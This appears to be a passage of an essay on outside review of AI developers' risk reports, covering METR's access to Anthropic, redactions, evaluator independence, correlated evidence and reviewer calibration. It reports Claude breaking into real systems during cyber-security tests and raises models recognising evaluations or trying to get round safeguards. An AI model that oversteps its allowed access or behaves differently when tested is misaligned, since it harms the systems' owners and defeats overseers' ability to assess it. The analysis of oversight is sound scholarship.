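The dispute about the threshold was over a few words. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would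 have informed readers better.

METR's range for the acceleration runs from about 1.3 to 3, so nobody can distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it turned an uncertain estimate into a clear statement that the company was below a limit, and only a reviewer who had read both versions could have noticed this.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence and to say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, and it did so. By contrast, four companies took part in the pilot study in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR could say that they had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked.

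Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, answered that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He thought publishing the causes of the speed-up would have revealed commercial secrets and shown other developers how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about. He promised a report on Anthropic's own analysis and its status under that policy.

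### Who the reviewers depend on

On 14 October, METR set out the terms it wanted for such work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists them as private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced its arrangement for the embedded team. Six METR employees have company hardware, desks and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. They may publicly challenge a redaction as long as they do not reveal what it covers. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

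The company chooses its evaluators and can end the arrangement. SE Gyges, who writes the newsletter Very Sane AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has, and METR's ties would disqualify an accountant from auditing the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

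METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its reviews, but it acknowledges that its research partly relies on AI companies giving it access to models and free use of them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says its requirements for evaluators include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. An organisation that studies the most advanced models will find it hard to avoid operational dependence on the few companies that have them.

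METR's record is better than Gyges's verdict suggests. It criticised the February report in public and contradicted Anthropic over the threshold in November. In both cases, however, it accepted the company's conclusion that the current risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR found a model too dangerous when the company badly wanted to use it. The company's power to choose its reviewers is also a problem, even if every reviewer is honest. From the five reviewers in the earlier example, Anthropic could pick the one who sincerely estimated 0.001.

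Preparing material for outside reviewers can uncover problems before the reviewers form an opinion. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber-security tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across records the search had missed while collecting material for METR in August, and found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A reviewer given only the July account could not have known about the fourth case.

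### Shared assumptions and missing feedback

Adding reviewers helps less if they have learned the same theories and read the same evidence. This could matter for the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). One of its main claims, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, rests on four weaker claims. The alignment assessment and experience with earlier models each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately bad training and an examination of the actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely".

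Whether these claims together make misalignment "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose the first claim leaves a 20% chance of misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and each of the others divides the odds by four.

- If the three are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 256, a probability of about 0.4%.
- If all three would miss the same kind of hidden misalignment, they count as only one, and the odds fall to 1 to 16, or about 6%.

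A model's ability to recognise tests could be a shared cause of this kind, and Anthropic lists this evaluation awareness among the limitations of its case. The report also contains a review by Claude, which may catch slips in reasoning but would be least reliable if the argument were wrong because training had left Claude misaligned in a way nobody had noticed.

Experts share blind spots. The physicists who assessed the American accelerator relied on the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, and the flaw in this reasoning went unnoticed for years. A panel for a seed AI should therefore include people who doubt the usual methods. Asking each of them to find one unstated assumption would be more useful than asking them for another overall probability.

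Weather forecasters learn how much to trust their judgement by checking their forecasts against the weather, but reviewers of catastrophic risk rarely get such feedback. If a reviewer clears 20 designs, giving each a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and nothing goes wrong, that record is only weak evidence that the estimate was right, because 20 safe designs would also be likely if the risk were 1 in 100 each.

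| True risk per design | Chance of 20 designs without a disaster |
|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.98 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.82 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.36 |

The clean record is only 2.7 times as likely for the excellent reviewer as for one who underestimated the risk fiftyfold. Organisers could instead score reviewers on smaller events, such as whether the next version will attempt to get round a safeguard. This would expose reviewers who are badly wrong about how models behave. But the tournament results give little reason to assume that skill at predicting near-term events carries over to predicting catastrophes.

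### Evidence the public cannot check

Readers outside Anthropic must take METR's November conclusions largely on trust, and METR itself said that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of an "intelligence explosion", meaning runaway self-improvement by AI, as saying that the report "is missing too much". Neither the sceptic nor METR can show whether METR misread the data.

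In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published in September, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that auditing is premature because companies do not yet make claims about loss of control that are precise enough to verify. She wants outside investigators to produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists who do not profit from faster progress could join the debate. Readers could also tell a careful evaluator from one who favors the company, which they cannot do if both publish only a verdict.

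McCandlish's defence of secrecy is strongest for details of what makes AI research faster, the subject he was discussing, because they could help a competitor. His defence is weaker for evidence about whether a model shares its makers' goals. If the company redacted the number of tests its assistant had recognised as tests, or the share of reviewers who thought the specification was wrong, it would protect few commercial secrets and leave outsiders unable to judge the two probabilities that contribute most to its risk.

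Some evidence will have to stay private, since describing an unrepaired weakness could help an attacker. The company could then give two teams that it did not choose the same full access to the evidence, have them work separately, and let each publish its probabilities before reading the other's. Outsiders still could not check the evidence, but they would see whether the two teams' estimates were close, such as 0.01 and 0.02, or far apart, such as 0.01 and 0.40.
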